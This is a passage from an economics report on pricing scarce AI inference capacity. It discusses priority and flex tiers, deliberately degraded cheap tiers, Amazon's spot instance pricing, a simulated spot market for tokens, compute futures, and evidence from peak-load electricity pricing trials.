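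Some customers have had problems with flex requests. In the forum thread *GPT-5 Flex models*, one wrote that users had reported failures for two months without getting a solution. A tester in *Critical bug using Flex model for GPT5 since last Monday* found that flex requests failed for GPT-5 nano but succeeded for other models. Those were internal server errors, so a software fault may have caused them, not a lack of chips. Forum complaints also don't show how common failures are.

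The evidence for priority is better, at least on speed. In *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?*, Bian, Yan and colleagues (2025) sent requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o over three days in September 2025. Priority cut the average response time from 9.39 to 5.08 seconds and made it less variable.

Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides (2026), in *Latency and Cost of Multi-Agent Intelligent Tutoring at Scale*, replayed about 100 real student questions through a tutoring program on Google's cloud that calls a model four times per question. At the priority level, which costs 1.8 times the standard price, the median wait stayed between 3.5 and 4 seconds as the number of simultaneous users rose from 1 to 50. At the standard level, the median wait rose from 4.1 seconds with one user to 9.3 with 40, then fell to 8.2 with 50. Two of the 1,034 standard requests failed, and none of the 1,034 priority requests did.

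The two levels used different groups of data centres, which may explain part of the gap. Fifty users are a tiny share of Google's traffic, so the standard level probably slowed down because Google limits how much each customer gets, or because that region was busy, rather than because Google as a whole was short of chips. The test therefore doesn't show how either level would perform in a severe shortage.

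Customers have trouble checking whether they received the priority they paid for. When a provider downgrades a priority request, the only notice is a field in the response, which a program can easily ignore. OpenAI offers some large customers credits if Fast mode misses its speed target on GPT-5.6 and earlier models, but it gives no speed guarantee for GPT-6 Astra. A customer in the thread *OpenAI "Priority" Tier SLA* complained that OpenAI had not explained its speed measurements well enough for buyers to reproduce them.

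### Making the cheap level worse on purpose

Some nineteenth-century railways carried third-class passengers in carriages without roofs, although a roof cost little. In 1849 the French engineer Jules Dupuit argued that the companies did this so that passengers who could afford second class would not travel third. *Damaged Goods* (Deneckere and McAfee, 1996) gave a modern theory of this practice, in which firms damage part of their output so that they can charge customers different prices. *Pricing Damaged Goods* (McAfee, 2007) gives the example of Sharp, which hid a control on a DVD player to make a cheaper version.

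An AI provider could earn more by deliberately delaying some answers. Suppose it has idle chips, and ten apps would each pay $3 for an instant answer but only 50 cents for one an hour later. Ten researchers would each pay $1 either way. If the provider can charge only one price, it does best at $3, sells only to the apps and earns $30. If it also sells answers delayed by an hour for $1, the researchers buy too and it earns $40. Deneckere and McAfee note that, as in this example, selling a delayed version can leave nobody worse off.

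With 25 researchers, however, the best single price is $1, and everyone gets an instant answer. Adding the delayed version lets the provider raise the price of instant answers to $3, so each app loses $2 and the researchers gain nothing.

Deliberately slowing the cheap level works because delay hurts the apps much more than the researchers. McAfee shows that offering a worse version isn't profitable when everyone values it at the same fraction of the full one. Lowering the chance of an answer comes close to that case, since halving the chance halves the value each user can expect. A provider therefore has more to gain from making its cheap level slow than from making it unreliable. *Optimal Price and Delay Differentiation in Large-Scale Queueing Systems* finds that a revenue-maximising firm may add delay to its lower classes. There is no public evidence that AI providers do this, but customers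 could hardly tell, since a batch job that comes back after twenty hours looks the same whether the chips were busy or idle.

A provider can also make a level worse by answering with a smaller model, but this can use more capacity than it saves if enough users ask again. Sanabria (2026), in *The Shadow Price of Intelligence*, gives an example with made-up figures, in which a strong model takes 100 milliseconds of chip time per request and a smaller one takes 60. The smaller model's answers fail users 60% of the time, and 80% of those users ask again. So 48% of attempts lead to another, and each task takes 1.92 attempts on average. The smaller model then uses 115 milliseconds per task, 15% more than the strong one, so switching to it during a surge would make the queue longer, although it saves 42% of the electricity. With these speeds, the smaller model uses more capacity whenever more than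 40% of attempts lead to a retry.

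## What happened when cloud companies sold spare capacity at changing prices?

Fixed priority prices stay the same whether the chips are busy or idle. In late 2009 Amazon began renting out idle machines in its cloud at a price that could change during the day. It called these virtual machines, rented by the hour, spot instances. Amazon already rented instances at a fixed on-demand price and sold guaranteed access for a yearly fee. Demand from these customers and from Amazon's own business varied, so some machines usually stood idle.

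### Bidding for spare machines

Customers who wanted a spare machine from Amazon bid the most they would pay per hour. Amazon published a spot price for each type of machine, ran the machines of everyone who had bid more, and charged them all that price. If the price later rose above a customer's bid, Amazon shut the machine down and did not charge for the unfinished hour.

Customers paid the spot price whatever they had bid, so a very high bid seemed to protect them from interruption at no extra cost, but the price could soar if several customers did this. If three machines are available and four customers bid $1,000, $1,000, $1,000 and $999.99 for one each, the highest losing bid sets a price of $999.99 for all three winners. Something like this probably happened in September 2011, when the spot price of one type of machine in Virginia briefly reached $999.99 an hour. Its on-demand price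 was a few dollars at most. Amazon later limited bids to ten times the on-demand price.

Outside such episodes, spot prices moved up and down within a narrow range. *Deconstructing Amazon EC2 Spot Instance Pricing* (Agmon Ben-Yehuda, Ben-Yehuda and colleagues, 2013) concluded that these movements mostly didn't result from real bidding, although several researchers had analysed them as if they did. The team used 64 price histories that other people had collected, one for each combination of eight machine types, four regions and two operating systems, mostly from late 2009 to July 2010. For every possible bid, they calculated how much of the time the spot price was at or below it, and so how much of the time a customer bidding that amount could have had a machine.

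In all 64 price histories, the percentage of time that a bid would have kept a machine running rose in a straight line as the bid rose from a floor price to a ceiling. For most machine types, a bid at the ceiling would have kept a machine running more than 95% of the time. When each spot price was divided by the on-demand price of the same machine, the lines for the Linux machines fell into two groups, one for Virginia and one shared by California, Ireland and Singapore. Customers in those three places faced different supply and demand, so it is hard to see how their separate bids could have produced identical patterns. Bidding between the floor and the ceiling also made little sense, because a slightly higher bid would have prevented nearly all interruptions.

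Agmon Ben-Yehuda and colleagues considered whether a group of customers could have coordinated their bids to create the pattern. Such a group would have needed a large share of the machines in all 64 markets, and Amazon required special approval for anyone who wanted more than 100. The simpler explanation was that Amazon had a hidden reserve price, below which it ignored bids, and kept changing it at random. The researchers found a formula that fitted the prices of nearly all the Windows machines in Singapore between April and July 2010:

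next price change = −0.7 × last price change + a random amount

The random amount has a standard deviation of 0.39 times the gap between the floor and ceiling prices, and the formula draws a new amount whenever the price would leave that range. With a floor of 20 cents and a ceiling of 30, the standard deviation is 3.9 cents. After a rise of 2 cents, the next change is on average a fall of about 1.4 cents. The formula does not use customers' bids.

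Orna Agmon Ben-Yehuda later told DCD, a data centre magazine, that 98% of the price histories from the first two years were consistent with an artificial algorithm. The evidence is indirect because Amazon did not disclose how it set prices, but nobody has offered a better explanation of why four regions followed the same pattern.

The researchers suspected that Amazon used a reserve price because it usually had more spare machines than customers. With 100 spare machines and 60 bidders, everyone gets a machine, so there is no losing bid to set the price and it falls to zero. A reserve price of 25 cents brings in some revenue, but a customer willing to pay at most 22 cents goes without while at least 40 machines stand idle. At a market-clearing price, that customer would have gotten a machine.

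### The end of bidding

Amazon dropped the auction in November 2017. It said customers would no longer have to study price histories and plan bids, and that prices would change gradually with longer-term trends in supply and demand. Customers can still set a maximum price, but Amazon now interrupts their work mainly when it needs the machines back.

This made prices more predictable but interruptions harder to predict. Under the old system, a customer with an urgent job could bid high and keep a machine while others lost theirs. Now Amazon decides who loses a machine without knowing whose work matters most, and a high maximum price gives no protection. The only sure way to avoid interruption is to pay the on-demand price.

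Rackspace's *History of Spot Instances* claims that the change made spot machines more expensive on average, and that Amazon raised prices in 2023 to push customers towards less popular types. Rackspace has sold spare machines by auction since 2024, so it has a commercial interest in this account. Even if the account is right, spot prices are supposed to be higher for machines in high demand. The average price also matters less than the number of idle machines, which Amazon doesn't publish.

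Amazon's auction ran for eight years, but it provides limited evidence about auctions because bids seldom set the price, at least in the years that researchers examined, and Amazon ended the bidding without publishing a comparison of the auction and the system that replaced it. The case does show that a large seller free to choose its own method preferred to set prices itself, both before and after 2017.

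### Whether a spot market pays

A cloud provider can earn less by running a spot market, even when the market works as intended. Abhishek, Kash and Key (2012) modelled a provider that sells machines at a fixed price and could also auction unused ones to customers who tolerate delays and interruptions. Their theory and simulations suggested that the provider would usually earn more from the fixed price alone, because some customers who would have paid it switch to the auction.

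Suppose a provider has ten machines. Six firms each pay the fixed price of $3 an hour, which brings in $18, and four machines are idle. Four researchers would pay up to $1 for a machine that the provider may take back. If the provider sells interruptible machines for $1, it gains $4 from the researchers and loses $2 for each firm that switches:

| Firms that switch | Provider's revenue per hour |
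|---|---|
| 0 | $22 |
| 1 | $20 |
| 2 | $18 |
| 3 | $16 |

The spot market can still raise total value even if it leaves the provider worse off. If interruptions cost each switching firm 50 cents an hour and three firms switch, the firms together gain $4.50 and the provider loses $2. The researchers break even because they pay exactly what the machines are worth to them, so total value rises by $2.50.

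Ludwig Dierks and Sven Seuken reached a more favourable result in *Cloud Pricing*, which also counts the provider's own costs when it interrupts a job. They derived a condition under which a provider can add a spot market, earn more and leave no customer worse off. In the example, if interruptions were frequent enough to cost each firm more than $2 an hour, no firm would switch to the spot market. The provider could then charge the researchers 90 cents and earn $21.60, and each researcher would be 10 cents better off. But a provider that needs interruptions to keep its firms paying $3 has a reason to interrupt more often than the shortage requires, just as it may have a reason to slow down a cheap priority level.

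AI providers have already taken most of this risk by selling flex and batch service at half price to any customer who wants to switch. It is still an open question whether they should vary the discount with the load on their chips.

### How much interruptions cost

The harm from an interruption depends on how much work the customer loses. If the seller has a 5% chance of taking the machine back each hour, and the job then has to start over, a ten-hour job needs 13.4 hours of machine time on average. A 40-hour job needs about 136 hours, so it would cost more on a spot machine at 60% off than on an ordinary one. Saving progress every hour avoids nearly all of this waste.

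Most requests to an AI model finish in seconds or minutes, so an interruption loses little work. A provider that runs the model itself can also pause a reply partway through and continue it later. Interruptions should therefore matter less to people who buy tokens than they did to Amazon's customers.

Interruptions are a bigger problem for companies that rent chips to run their own model. Amazon gives two minutes' warning, and Mithril, the company that auctions spare chips, gives five. Zhu assumes that loading a model takes 30 seconds if it fits on one chip, 90 seconds if it needs two, and five minutes if it needs eight. A company with the smallest model could have a replacement running before it lost the first machine. A company with the largest would be offline for three minutes on Amazon and would have just enough time on Mithril. Both would need to find another free machine, which is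 hardest when other customers are losing theirs too.

Software can reduce the damage from interruptions. Miao and colleagues built SpotServe, which uses the warning period to move half-finished replies to other machines. They reported that serving language models this way cost 54% less than using only on-demand machines. That saving depends on the spot discount staying large and on interruptions not hitting every machine at once.

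Customers have little information about the risk of losing their machines. Amazon publishes the share of each type of machine that it took back over the past month, but only in broad bands, the highest being "more than 20%". A company using a type in that band can't tell whether it would lose a quarter of its machines or most of them.

### A spot price for tokens

Zhu's model adapts the cloud spot market to inference. A provider sells interactive service at a fixed price and spot service at a price it can change every 15 minutes. Spot work has a deadline, and the provider can pause it at any time to serve interactive users.

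Interactive tokens take more chip time to produce than spot tokens because they are produced in smaller batches, so the provider has to count them differently. The largest model in Zhu's example runs on eight chips and must give each interactive user at least 30 tokens a second, which limits it to 133 users at once and about 4,000 tokens a second in total. When it handles only spot work, it can process 256 requests together and produce about 5,610 tokens a second. Each interactive token therefore displaces 1.4 spot tokens. For the other two models, the figures are 1.24 and 1.51.

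The best spot price depends on what buyers will pay and on what the capacity could earn elsewhere. Zhu assumes that buyers' willingness to pay is spread evenly between zero and the interactive price, since no one would pay more for slow service than for fast. If π is the interactive price, p the spot price and c the cost of capacity, the provider's profit for each token that buyers would take for free is

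(p − c) × (1 − p/π)

The first factor is the profit on each token sold, and the second is the share of potential buyers who buy. Their product is largest when p is halfway between π and c. The cost c includes electricity, but in busy hours it is mostly what the same chips could earn from other work.

If the interactive price is $3 per million tokens and spare capacity costs nothing, the best spot price is $1.50, which matches the half-price discount that providers offer today. If capacity costs $1.20 per million tokens because the chips are busy, the best spot price rises to $2.10. If buyers would use 100 million tokens when tokens are free, they buy 30 million at $2.10 and the provider earns a $27 profit. At $1.50 they buy 50 million and the profit is $15.

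Half price is the best discount here only because of the assumption about willingness to pay, and Zhu warns against treating it as a general law. If many buyers would pay very little, a deeper discount would earn more when the chips are idle.

The midpoint price maximises the provider's profit, not the total benefit to users and provider. When spare capacity costs nothing, a price of $1.50 halves the number of tokens people use while chips sit idle. Users and provider together get $112.50 of value, compared with $150 if the tokens were free. Zhu shows that a provider selling on a competitive exchange would charge only c, which is close to zero in a quiet hour and $1.20 in the busy one. The rest of the midpoint price comes from the provider's market power.

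In a busy hour, raising the price to the clearing level leaves buyers worse off as a group, but the provider gains more than they lose. Suppose the chips have room for only 30 million tokens, so that $2.10 is the clearing price. If the provider charges $1.50 instead and serves a random 30 million of the 50 million tokens requested, its revenue falls by $18. Buyers as a group gain $9, because they save more from the lower price than they lose from the random selection. Total value falls by $9. Whether the higher price does more good depends on who the buyers are and what the provider does with the money.

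Later deadlines lower these busy-hour prices. If capacity costs $1.20 now but will cost nothing in three hours, a buyer who needs the result within the hour pays $2.10, while one who can wait four hours pays little more than $1.50 because the provider can do the work in the quiet period. In Zhu's calculations for the medium model on a day of high demand, the peak spot price was 78% of the interactive price for work due within 15 minutes, 68% for work due within an hour and 53% for work due within four hours.

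A spot market can also make interactive service more reliable. Without one, a provider's spare copies of a model earn nothing when demand matches the forecast. If the provider can sell time on those copies, it can afford to keep more of them. If chips cost $2.50 an hour and spot work covers half the cost of a spare copy, the optimal probability of running short of interactive capacity falls from 5.8–7.7% to 3–4%, depending on the model.

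### A simulated week

Zhu tested the approach by simulating a provider with 512 chips and three models, repeated with 20 random variations in demand. Interactive use followed the daily pattern of a real marketplace, and spot work had a two-hour deadline. In the simulation, a new model's launch on Wednesday doubled interactive demand for the largest model for five hours. On Friday, the electricity grid asked the data centre to cut its maximum power to 62% of normal for two hours.

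Zhu's baseline was a provider that sells spot service at half price, limits how much it accepts, and keeps the same number of chips on each model all week. Zhu then let the provider change its spot prices, move chips between models, or do both.

| What the provider can change | Weekly profit | Gain in profit | Spot buyers' surplus | Average wait for spot work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (half price) | $344,100 | – | $54,700 | 11 minutes |
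| Spot prices | $353,400 | 2.7% | $56,000 | 16 minutes |
| Chips assigned to each model | $361,900 | 5.2% | $57,000 | 10 minutes |
| Both | $369,800 | 7.4% | $58,300 | 15 minutes |

Buyers' surplus, the most that buyers would have paid minus what they did pay, rose by 6.5% when the provider changed both, even though prices were above half price in busy hours. The provider served about 6% more spot work, partly because buyers could submit as much as they wanted at its prices, whereas the fixed-price provider set its limit before it knew the demand. But buyers waited longer. The slowest 5% of spot tokens took at least 51 minutes, up from 33, and 0.07% missed the deadline, for which buyers got a refund.

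Moving chips helped buyers more than changing prices did. A provider that kept today's half-price discount but moved its chips more often would have achieved about two-thirds of the gain to buyers and 70% of the gain in profit.

On the five ordinary days, profit rose by only 2.5%, almost entirely because of changing prices. The fixed discount was nearly right for most of the day and lost money only during a few evening hours when capacity was scarce. Most of the week's gain came from Wednesday, when profit rose 38.4%, and Friday, when it rose 7.4%.

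Changing the spot price alone did not help interactive users in Wednesday's surge. In one run, the fixed-price provider and the provider that could change only its spot prices each failed to serve 0.6 billion interactive tokens at the promised speed. Interactive requests already had priority over spot work, so discouraging spot buyers freed no extra capacity for them. Interactive users needed more copies of the model. The provider that could also move chips increased the chips on the largest model from 216 to 360, and its shortfall was only 0.01 billion tokens.

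Zhu held the interactive price fixed and assumed that interactive demand wouldn't respond to price changes. The simulation therefore can't show whether charging interactive users more during the surge would have led some of them to wait or use a smaller model. Measuring that response would be the most direct test of pricing in a shortage.

About half of the extra profit, $13,300 of $25,600 a week, came from avoiding penalties for slow interactive service. Zhu set these penalties at five times the price of the tokens to represent refunds and lost goodwill. A provider that doesn't promise a particular speed would gain less, at least in the short run. Zhu describes the percentages as indications of size because the fleet, prices and events are all invented.

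Real buyers might also wait for a better price, whereas the simulated ones only decide whether to submit work at the current price. If the provider published its prices a few hours ahead, as Zhu suggests, buyers could move work out of the peak, or they could all move to the same cheap hour and create a new peak. A simulation also can't show that a provider would follow the pricing rule. Buyers can't observe the cost of capacity, so they couldn't tell whether a price was high because chips were busy or because a hidden algorithm kept it high, as Amazon's apparently did.

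Longer deadlines are a simpler way to get some of the same benefit. The fixed-price provider earned $341,000 a week with a 15-minute deadline and $350,200 with an eight-hour one, because it could do more of the work in quiet periods. Today's batch services allow a full day, so they probably capture some of the value of changing prices already. In the simulation, though, changing prices and moving chips still added 6.1% to profit with the eight-hour deadline.

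### Futures on chip rents

Spot prices leave buyers unsure what they will pay next month, and chip rents have been volatile enough for this to matter. The research firm Allium found that hourly prices can vary by as much as 137% within a year (quoted in Roberts 2026, *Kalshi's CEO is racing to build a futures market*). CME Group's futures on chip rents were meant to reduce this uncertainty. They were due to start trading on 5 October 2026 but were still not trading as of early December.

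The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, has twice delayed CME's AI compute futures. It first extended its review to 9 November because the contracts raised novel or complex issues, according to *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. In November 金融界, citing The Information and the *Financial Times*, reported that CME had agreed on 4 November to wait at least another 60 days, on the condition that no other regulated exchange could launch similar contracts in the meantime. Trading therefore cannot start before early 2027.

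Regulators worry mainly about the price index that would decide how much each contract pays. Most chips change hands under private agreements between companies, and a few large suppliers dominate the market. Semafor notes that neither Silicon Data, whose index CME would use, nor its competitor Ornn can see the contracts of the biggest companies, such as Google and Meta. Their indices rely on data from smaller cloud companies, whose prices tend to be more volatile.

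Andrawes Bahou, who runs the start-up Compute Desk, told the CFTC that someone could move an index based on short-term rentals fairly cheaply because few deals take place. A trader with a large futures position could rent a few chips at an inflated price and make the money back many times over on the futures. Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia, warned that related companies could trade with each other to create the appearance of demand.

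Don Wilson, whose trading firm DRW has invested in Silicon Data, argues that Silicon Data's indices are hard to manipulate because they use data from many cloud companies (Kutler 2026, *Can't Get Enough 'Compute'?*). He thinks it is a mistake to delay the futures contracts with a long consultation. But the history of Amazon's spot prices gives some support to the CFTC's caution. Researchers had treated those prices as evidence of supply and demand, but a futures contract tied to them would have paid out largely according to one seller's algorithm.

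Small bets on chip rents do trade on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket, which offer contracts that pay a fixed amount if a certain event happens. On 6 August, for example, a Kalshi customer could pay 30 cents for a contract that would pay $1 if the average rent of an H200 in August was above $5 an hour. Bautzer (2026) reported in *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures* that CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, questioned why the CFTC was reviewing CME's futures for so long when Kalshi already sold something similar.

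A contract like Kalshi's is a poor substitute for a futures contract. It pays the same $1 whether the rent is $5.01 or $8, although a company renting one chip for a month would owe about $2,180 more at $8. The market is also tiny. According to Allium, Kalshi's chip contracts had a total face value of $4.4 million up to 27 July, and Polymarket's had a total of $285,000. Two days before a contract closed, its price was typically still about 10% away from the final result.

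A futures market would need companies on both sides that want protection from price changes. Firms that rent out chips lose money when rents fall, and AI start-ups that cannot afford long contracts lose money when rents rise. Semafor reports doubts that the largest companies will take part, since they benefit from prices that outsiders cannot see. Other futures markets have failed for lack of participants. Roberts cites a planned market for Californian almonds, which never attracted enough speculators and lacked an agreed standard product.

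Futures on chip rents do little to help people who buy tokens. On 20 October, the Hyperliquid Policy Center asked the CFTC to also allow contracts on the price of inference tokens, according to EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026). These would protect a company whose main cost is its API bill, but each contract would have to specify whose tokens it covers. Tokens from a small model and tokens from the strongest one differ even more than two kinds of chip do, and the provider could change the price of its tokens at any time.

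## Do peak prices for electricity shift demand, and who pays more?

Amazon's spot price applied only to machines that its other customers had left idle. Some electricity companies charge ordinary households more at busy hours. Several have tested this in randomised trials, and cloud companies have not, so electricity offers better evidence on whether higher peak prices reduce peak use.

### Making peak users pay for capacity

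A power company needs enough plants for its busiest hour, and some stand idle the rest of the time. According to the theory of peak-load pricing, which the French economist Marcel Boiteux helped to develop, people who use electricity at the busy hour should pay for the plants, because their use makes the company build more. Everyone else should pay only the running cost, which is mostly fuel.

Suppose a company sells electricity in two periods of equal length, day and night. A unit of capacity costs 5 cents per 24 hours and can supply one unit of electricity in each period, at a running cost of 2 cents per unit. At a price of p cents per unit, customers buy 115 − 5p units during the day and 85 − 5p at night.

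| | One price | Peak pricing |
|---|---|---|
| Day price, cents | 5 | 7 |
| Night price, cents | 5 | 2 |
| Units sold by day | 90 | 80 |
| Units sold at night | 60 | 75 |
| Capacity needed | 90 | 80 |
| Revenue, equal to total cost, cents | 750 | 710 |

The company breaks even under both one price and peak pricing. With one price, night users pay 180 of the 450 cents that the capacity costs, although the company would need the same capacity without them. Peak pricing lets the company sell slightly more electricity with 11% less capacity. Day users are 170 cents worse off and night users 202.5 cents better off, so total benefit rises by 32.5 cents.

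The company can also use the day price to decide when to build. If day demand grows by 10 units at every price, the company must charge 9 cents to match demand to its 80 units of capacity. Each unit then earns 7 cents above its running cost, but another unit of capacity costs only 5, so building is profitable until the price is back at 7. If day demand shrinks by 10 units instead, the price falls to 5 cents and the company shouldn't replace a worn-out plant. A company without competitors may choose not to build when demand grows, since it can profit from keeping the price at 9.

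Low night prices can also attract so much use that night becomes the new peak. If night demand were 95 − 5p, a price of 2 cents would bring in 85 units, more than the company sells by day. Both periods should then share the cost of capacity. The right prices would be 6.5 cents by day and 2.5 cents at night, and the company would sell 82.5 units in each period.

Most households are never charged peak prices for electricity. In *Default Effects and Follow-On Behavior*, a study of Sacramento, Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues (2020) show that Californian wholesale prices in June 2011 stayed below 6 cents per kilowatt-hour (about what a small electric heater uses in an hour) most of the time but passed $1 at critical moments. Yet in 2018 more than 94% of American residential customers paid a rate that did not vary with the time of day. Use of time-varying rates is growing. In *Retail rate design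 in the US*, Faruqui and Tang (2025) report that 9.4% of American households were on time-of-use rates in 2022 and that the share may reach 25–35% by 2030.

### How much households cut back

Time-of-use rates are higher during fixed hours, such as 4 to 8 p.m. on weekdays. Critical-peak rates add a very high price on perhaps a dozen days a year, usually announced a day ahead. Under real-time pricing, the price changes every hour with the wholesale market.

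The consultancy Brattle keeps a database of trials of such rates, called Arcturus. *Arcturus 2.0* (Faruqui, Sergici and Warner, 2017) combines 337 tests from 63 pilot schemes in nine countries. Households used about 5% less electricity at the peak when the peak price was twice the off-peak price, and about 10% less when it was four times as high. With a smart thermostat or a display showing their use, the cuts at those price ratios were 9% and 16%. By the end of 2022, the database held 397 results (Sergici, Faruqui and Tang, 2023, *Do Customers Respond to Time Varying Rates*).

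In 84% of the tests in the 2017 analysis, the households had volunteered. Volunteers tend to watch their energy use more closely than their neighbours do, and Faruqui and colleagues found that households enrolled by default cut their peak use by 3.9 percentage points less than volunteers did.

*Different Prices for Different Slices* (Kahn-Lang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used stricter criteria, excluding small studies and those that compared volunteers with everyone else. This left 140 estimates from 39 American papers. Peak demand fell by 16% per participant on average, and by 12% in the randomised trials, but the range of uncertainty ran from no effect to a cut of 40%. Most of the peak demand results came from schemes with special prices on a few critical days. Time-of-use rates cut everyday use during expensive hours by only about 3% in summer and 1% in winter.

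The two reviews disagree about how much the size of the price gap matters. Kahn-Lang and colleagues found that an extra 10 cents per kilowatt-hour added 1.3 percentage points to the everyday response, but that higher prices on critical days did not bring larger cuts. Every critical-day price in their data was at least 30 cents above the normal price. Perhaps a price that high gets people's attention, and a higher one changes little because they have little left to switch off. In Arcturus, each extra cent adds less than the one before, which partly fits this explanation.

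### Notice, displays and defaults

*Knowledge is (Less) Power* (Jessoe and Rapson, 2013) reports a randomised trial with 437 households in Connecticut in the summer of 2011. A control group paid normal prices. A second group faced six short price rises, three of 50 cents per kilowatt-hour with a day's notice and three of $1.25 with 30 minutes' notice. A third group faced the same prices and also got a display showing the home's electricity use in real time.

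Households without a display cut their use by about 7% when they had a day's notice of a price rise, and hardly at all when they had 30 minutes' notice of a rise two and a half times as large. Households with a display cut theirs by 17% and 8% respectively, although the 8% could be due to chance. Jessoe and Rapson think the displays taught people which appliances use the most electricity, since the households that checked them most often also cut their use the most. But 28 of the 100 households due to receive a display dropped out, and the participants were volunteers and wealthier than average.

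Households in this trial cut their electricity use more than they shifted it to other hours. Those with displays also used about 10% less in the two hours before and after a price rise announced a day ahead. Fowlie and colleagues likewise found that people used less before the peak, when they could have pre-cooled their homes at a lower price.

The Sacramento trial tested whether peak pricing works only if people choose it. The city's electricity company randomly divided households into groups, then invited some to join a new rate and moved others onto one unless they objected. One rate charged 75 cents per kilowatt-hour from 4 to 7 p.m. on twelve days each summer, and another charged 27 cents during those hours every weekday. The ordinary price was about 9 to 18 cents, depending on how much electricity a household used that month.

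About 20% of the invited households joined. Of those enrolled by default, more than 95% were on the new rate when it began, and about 90% still were at the end of the second summer. On critical days, volunteers cut their hourly use by 0.66 kilowatt-hours, about a quarter. Households that stayed only because they had done nothing cut theirs by 0.24, about a tenth. Enrolling everyone by default still reduced peak use more, by 0.31 kilowatt-hours per household compared with 0.13 from inviting people to join, because these households far outnumbered the volunteers.

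Default enrolment would also have saved the electricity company about $55 million after costs if it had extended the critical-peak rate to all its customers for ten years, while inviting them to join would barely have broken even. Most of the savings would have come from needing fewer power plants, as the theory of peak-load pricing predicts.

People's choices were a poor guide to which rate suited them. Nearly half of the households that left the critical-peak rate could have expected to save money by staying. This is a problem for any scheme that relies on users to choose the right option for themselves, including the priority menus that some providers sell, at least when the amounts at stake are small. For almost every household in Sacramento, the new rate would have changed the monthly bill by less than $10 if they had kept using electricity as before.

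### Spain's hourly prices

In October 2015 Spain made hourly prices the default for households. *Estimating the Elasticity to Real-Time Pricing* (Fabra, Rapson and colleagues, 2021) studied hourly meter readings from about 18,000 homes, some on hourly prices and some on fixed ones. Because high demand also pushes prices up, the paper used price changes caused by forecasts of wind power, which have little to do with how much electricity a home wants. Households on hourly prices responded no more to these changes than households on fixed prices.

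The likely reasons are that the price varied little and few people noticed. The most expensive hour of the day cost on average only 23% more than the cheapest. Moving all its use to the cheapest hour would have saved a household €1.91 a month, and moving a tenth of it would have saved 19 cents. In a survey, 64% of households did not know which kind of contract they had. Only 9% of one supplier's customers used its app to see the prices, typically once every 16 weeks.

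The Spanish result is less of an exception than it looks. At a price ratio of 1.23, the version of Faruqui and colleagues' equation that accounts for default enrolment predicts a cut of about 0.1%. In 2021 Spain also made time-of-use charges compulsory, with a much larger price gap, and the network charge is now about 33 times as high at peak hours as at night. *Measuring the impact of time-of-use pricing on electricity consumption* found that this reduced use in the expensive hours.

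| Trial or scheme | How people joined | Price change | Cut in peak use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut, price only | Volunteered | Up 50 cents, a day's notice | 7% |
| Connecticut, with display | Volunteered | Up 50 cents, a day's notice | 17% |
| Sacramento, critical days | Volunteered | About 4.5 times the usual price | About 25% |
| Sacramento, critical days | By default | About 4.5 times the usual price | About 10% |
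| Spain, hourly prices | By default | 23% between cheapest and dearest hour | None |

Automation seems to matter even more than price. Kahn-Lang and colleagues found that offering a smart thermostat or similar device with the new rate increased the cut in peak demand by 22 percentage points, which is more than the average effect. A smart thermostat can respond to prices without its owner having to remember them. Simple rates also worked better than complicated ones. Critical-peak prices alone cut peak demand by 8 percentage points more than mixtures of critical-peak and daily prices.

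### Who pays more

With one price for all hours, households that use most of their electricity at quiet times subsidise those that use it at the peak. Whether peak prices help poorer households therefore depends on when they use electricity.

*The Distributional Impacts of Real-Time Pricing* (Cahana, Fabra and colleagues, 2022) reviews earlier studies, with mixed findings. Faruqui and others found that low-income households gained from critical-peak prices, partly because they used electricity more evenly over the day. Borenstein found that their bills hardly changed. Horowitz and Lave found that in Commonwealth Edison's service area in Illinois, hourly prices would have cost small households more, and that low-income households were especially likely to lose.

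Reguant, Fabra and Wang (2025), in *The Distributional Impacts of Time-Varying Electricity Pricing*, calculated what 1.3 million Spanish households would have paid under different rates that bring in the same total revenue, assuming their electricity use did not change. They estimated each household's income from its pattern of use and the distribution of incomes in its postcode.

| Income group | One price all year, € a month | Hourly prices | Time-of-use | Share paying more under time-of-use |
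|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest fifth | 48.4 | 48.4 | 47.8 | 39% |
| Middle fifth | 55.9 | 55.9 | 55.7 | 44% |
| Richest fifth | 60.6 | 60.6 | 61.5 | 54% |

Time-of-use prices moved a little money from rich to poor, because richer households used more of their electricity at peak hours. Hourly prices made almost no difference on average. Poorer households gained from using less at expensive times of day, but they relied more on electric heaters and lost about as much when prices rose in winter. The 2022 version of the study concluded that hourly prices were slightly worse for the poor, and the later version lacks data for December, when heating matters most. The true effect of hourly prices is probably close to zero, and its direction is uncertain.

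Average bills don't show how much a household's bills vary from month to month. Under hourly prices, the monthly bills of the poorest fifth varied by 36% of their average, the most of any group, compared with 33% under a single price and 30% under time-of-use prices. This variation matters more to a family with no savings, which may have to buy less food in an expensive January. Poorer households also find it harder to avoid high prices. Kahn-Lang and colleagues estimate that poorer households cut peak demand by 12 percentage points less than other households, or 5 points less when comparing people within the same study. The gap seemed to disappear when everyone received automatic controls, though few studies tested this.

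### Texas, February 2021

Spanish prices were stable in the years these studies cover. In Texas, a small company, Griddy, sold electricity to 29,000 customers at the wholesale price plus a monthly fee of about $10. To attract more supply during a winter storm in February 2021, the state regulator raised the wholesale price to $9,000 per megawatt-hour, compared with an average of $35. The Texas Tribune's *Griddy Energy customers may be off the hook for exorbitant energy bills* (2021) reports that, according to an independent monitor, the grid operator kept the price there 32 hours too long and overcharged power companies by $16 billion.

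A household that normally paid 3 cents per kilowatt-hour now paid $9. Joshua Rhodes, an energy researcher at the University of Texas, told The Texas Tribune that this raised the daily cost of the same amount of electricity from about $1 to $290. Some customers reported bills of more than $15,000. Griddy couldn't pay what it owed the grid operator and went bankrupt. CBS News' *Griddy Energy settles with Texas, releasing customers from $9,000 power bills* reports that, under a settlement with the state, customers did not have to pay for 15 to 19 February.

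The high price did little to ration electricity, because most Texan households paid fixed rates and had no financial reason to use less. Frozen equipment had also shut down many power plants, and a high price could not restart them quickly. The grid operator therefore ordered blackouts that it meant to rotate between neighbourhoods, but the shortage was so severe that many homes had no power for days. Millions of people lost power, and Moon and Levenson of CNN reported at least 210 deaths in the storm.

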